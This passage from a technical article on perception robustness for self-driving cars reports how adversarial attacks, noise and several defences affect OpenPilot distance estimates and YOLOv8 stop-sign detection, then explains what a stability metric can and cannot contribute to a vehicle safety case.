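With an error of 34 metres, a car 20 metres ahead would appear to be 54 metres away. Tests with random noise barely revealed this weakness, much as they missed nearby decision boundaries in classifiers. But the averages may exaggerate the contrast. Noise can cause both overestimates and underestimates, which cancel when averaged, so the typical error under noise could be much larger than the average of 0.30 metres.

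For stop signs, the results were reversed. YOLOv8 found 63% of signs under Gaussian noise and 89% under Auto-PGD. The paper gives neither the noise level nor the attack radii, and Auto-PGD did less damage than the single-step attack, although it is generally the stronger of the two. These results are therefore not good evidence that noise is more dangerous than a search for errors. The perturbations may have differed in size, or Auto-PGD may have used an unsuitable objective.

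The defences also show why a single average can mislead. Randomly resizing and padding the images cut the Auto-PGD error for cars within 20 metres from 34.45 to 5.04 metres, but made the network underestimate the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away by 21 metres. Adversarial training on a mixture of attacks reduced the close-range error to 5.84 metres, but even under Gaussian noise the retrained network underestimated distances in the farthest range by 43 metres, which could cause needless braking.

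Another defence used a diffusion model to repair each image before OpenPilot processed it. The close-range error under Auto-PGD fell to 4.98 metres, but the repair took one to two seconds per image. At 30 mph, a vehicle travels 13 to 27 metres in that time, so it could cover its whole dry stopping distance during the delay alone.

### Roughness in a safety case

Developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence supporting each claim. Salay and colleagues divide the risk of a crash caused by perception errors into three factors: how often a dangerous situation arises, how often the detector then makes a harmful sequence of errors, and how often that sequence ends in a crash.

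In their example, they cautiously assumed a stopped car at every intersection, one intersection every 500 metres, and a crash after every harmful sequence. Their final bound is one crash per 10,000 approaches, or about one per 5,000 kilometres. Crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of that bound, although they made up only 3.5% of the data. The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowds, but with only 67 crowded test frames, the team had to allow for a rate of 11%.

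Roughness can't supply any of the three factors, because it doesn't measure how often the detector is wrong. If the tester used noise measured from the actual camera, roughness could support the narrower claim that sensor noise alone rarely changes the output, but the other claims need their own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise rarely changes the output | Roughness, measured with the camera's own noise |
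| The detector rarely misses objects in fog, at night or in crowds | Labelled frames from each condition, with confidence bounds |
| Misses rarely last long enough to affect braking | Lengths of gaps in recorded approaches |
| Recognition comes in time | Distance at which it becomes stable, compared with the stopping distance on wet and dry roads |
| An attacker cannot easily cause a dangerous error | Attacks designed against the detector, tracker and planner together |
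| The remaining errors rarely cause a crash | Simulated and real drives with errors introduced on purpose |

Roughness may be more useful for deciding where to look for this evidence. Because it needs no human labels, a tester can compute it on large amounts of ordinary driving video and send the least stable frames for labelling. Testers can also use it as a quick check after retraining. A sharp rise would be a reason to investigate before any road test, but an unchanged score would not justify skipping the other tests, since the new network could miss different objects just as consistently.
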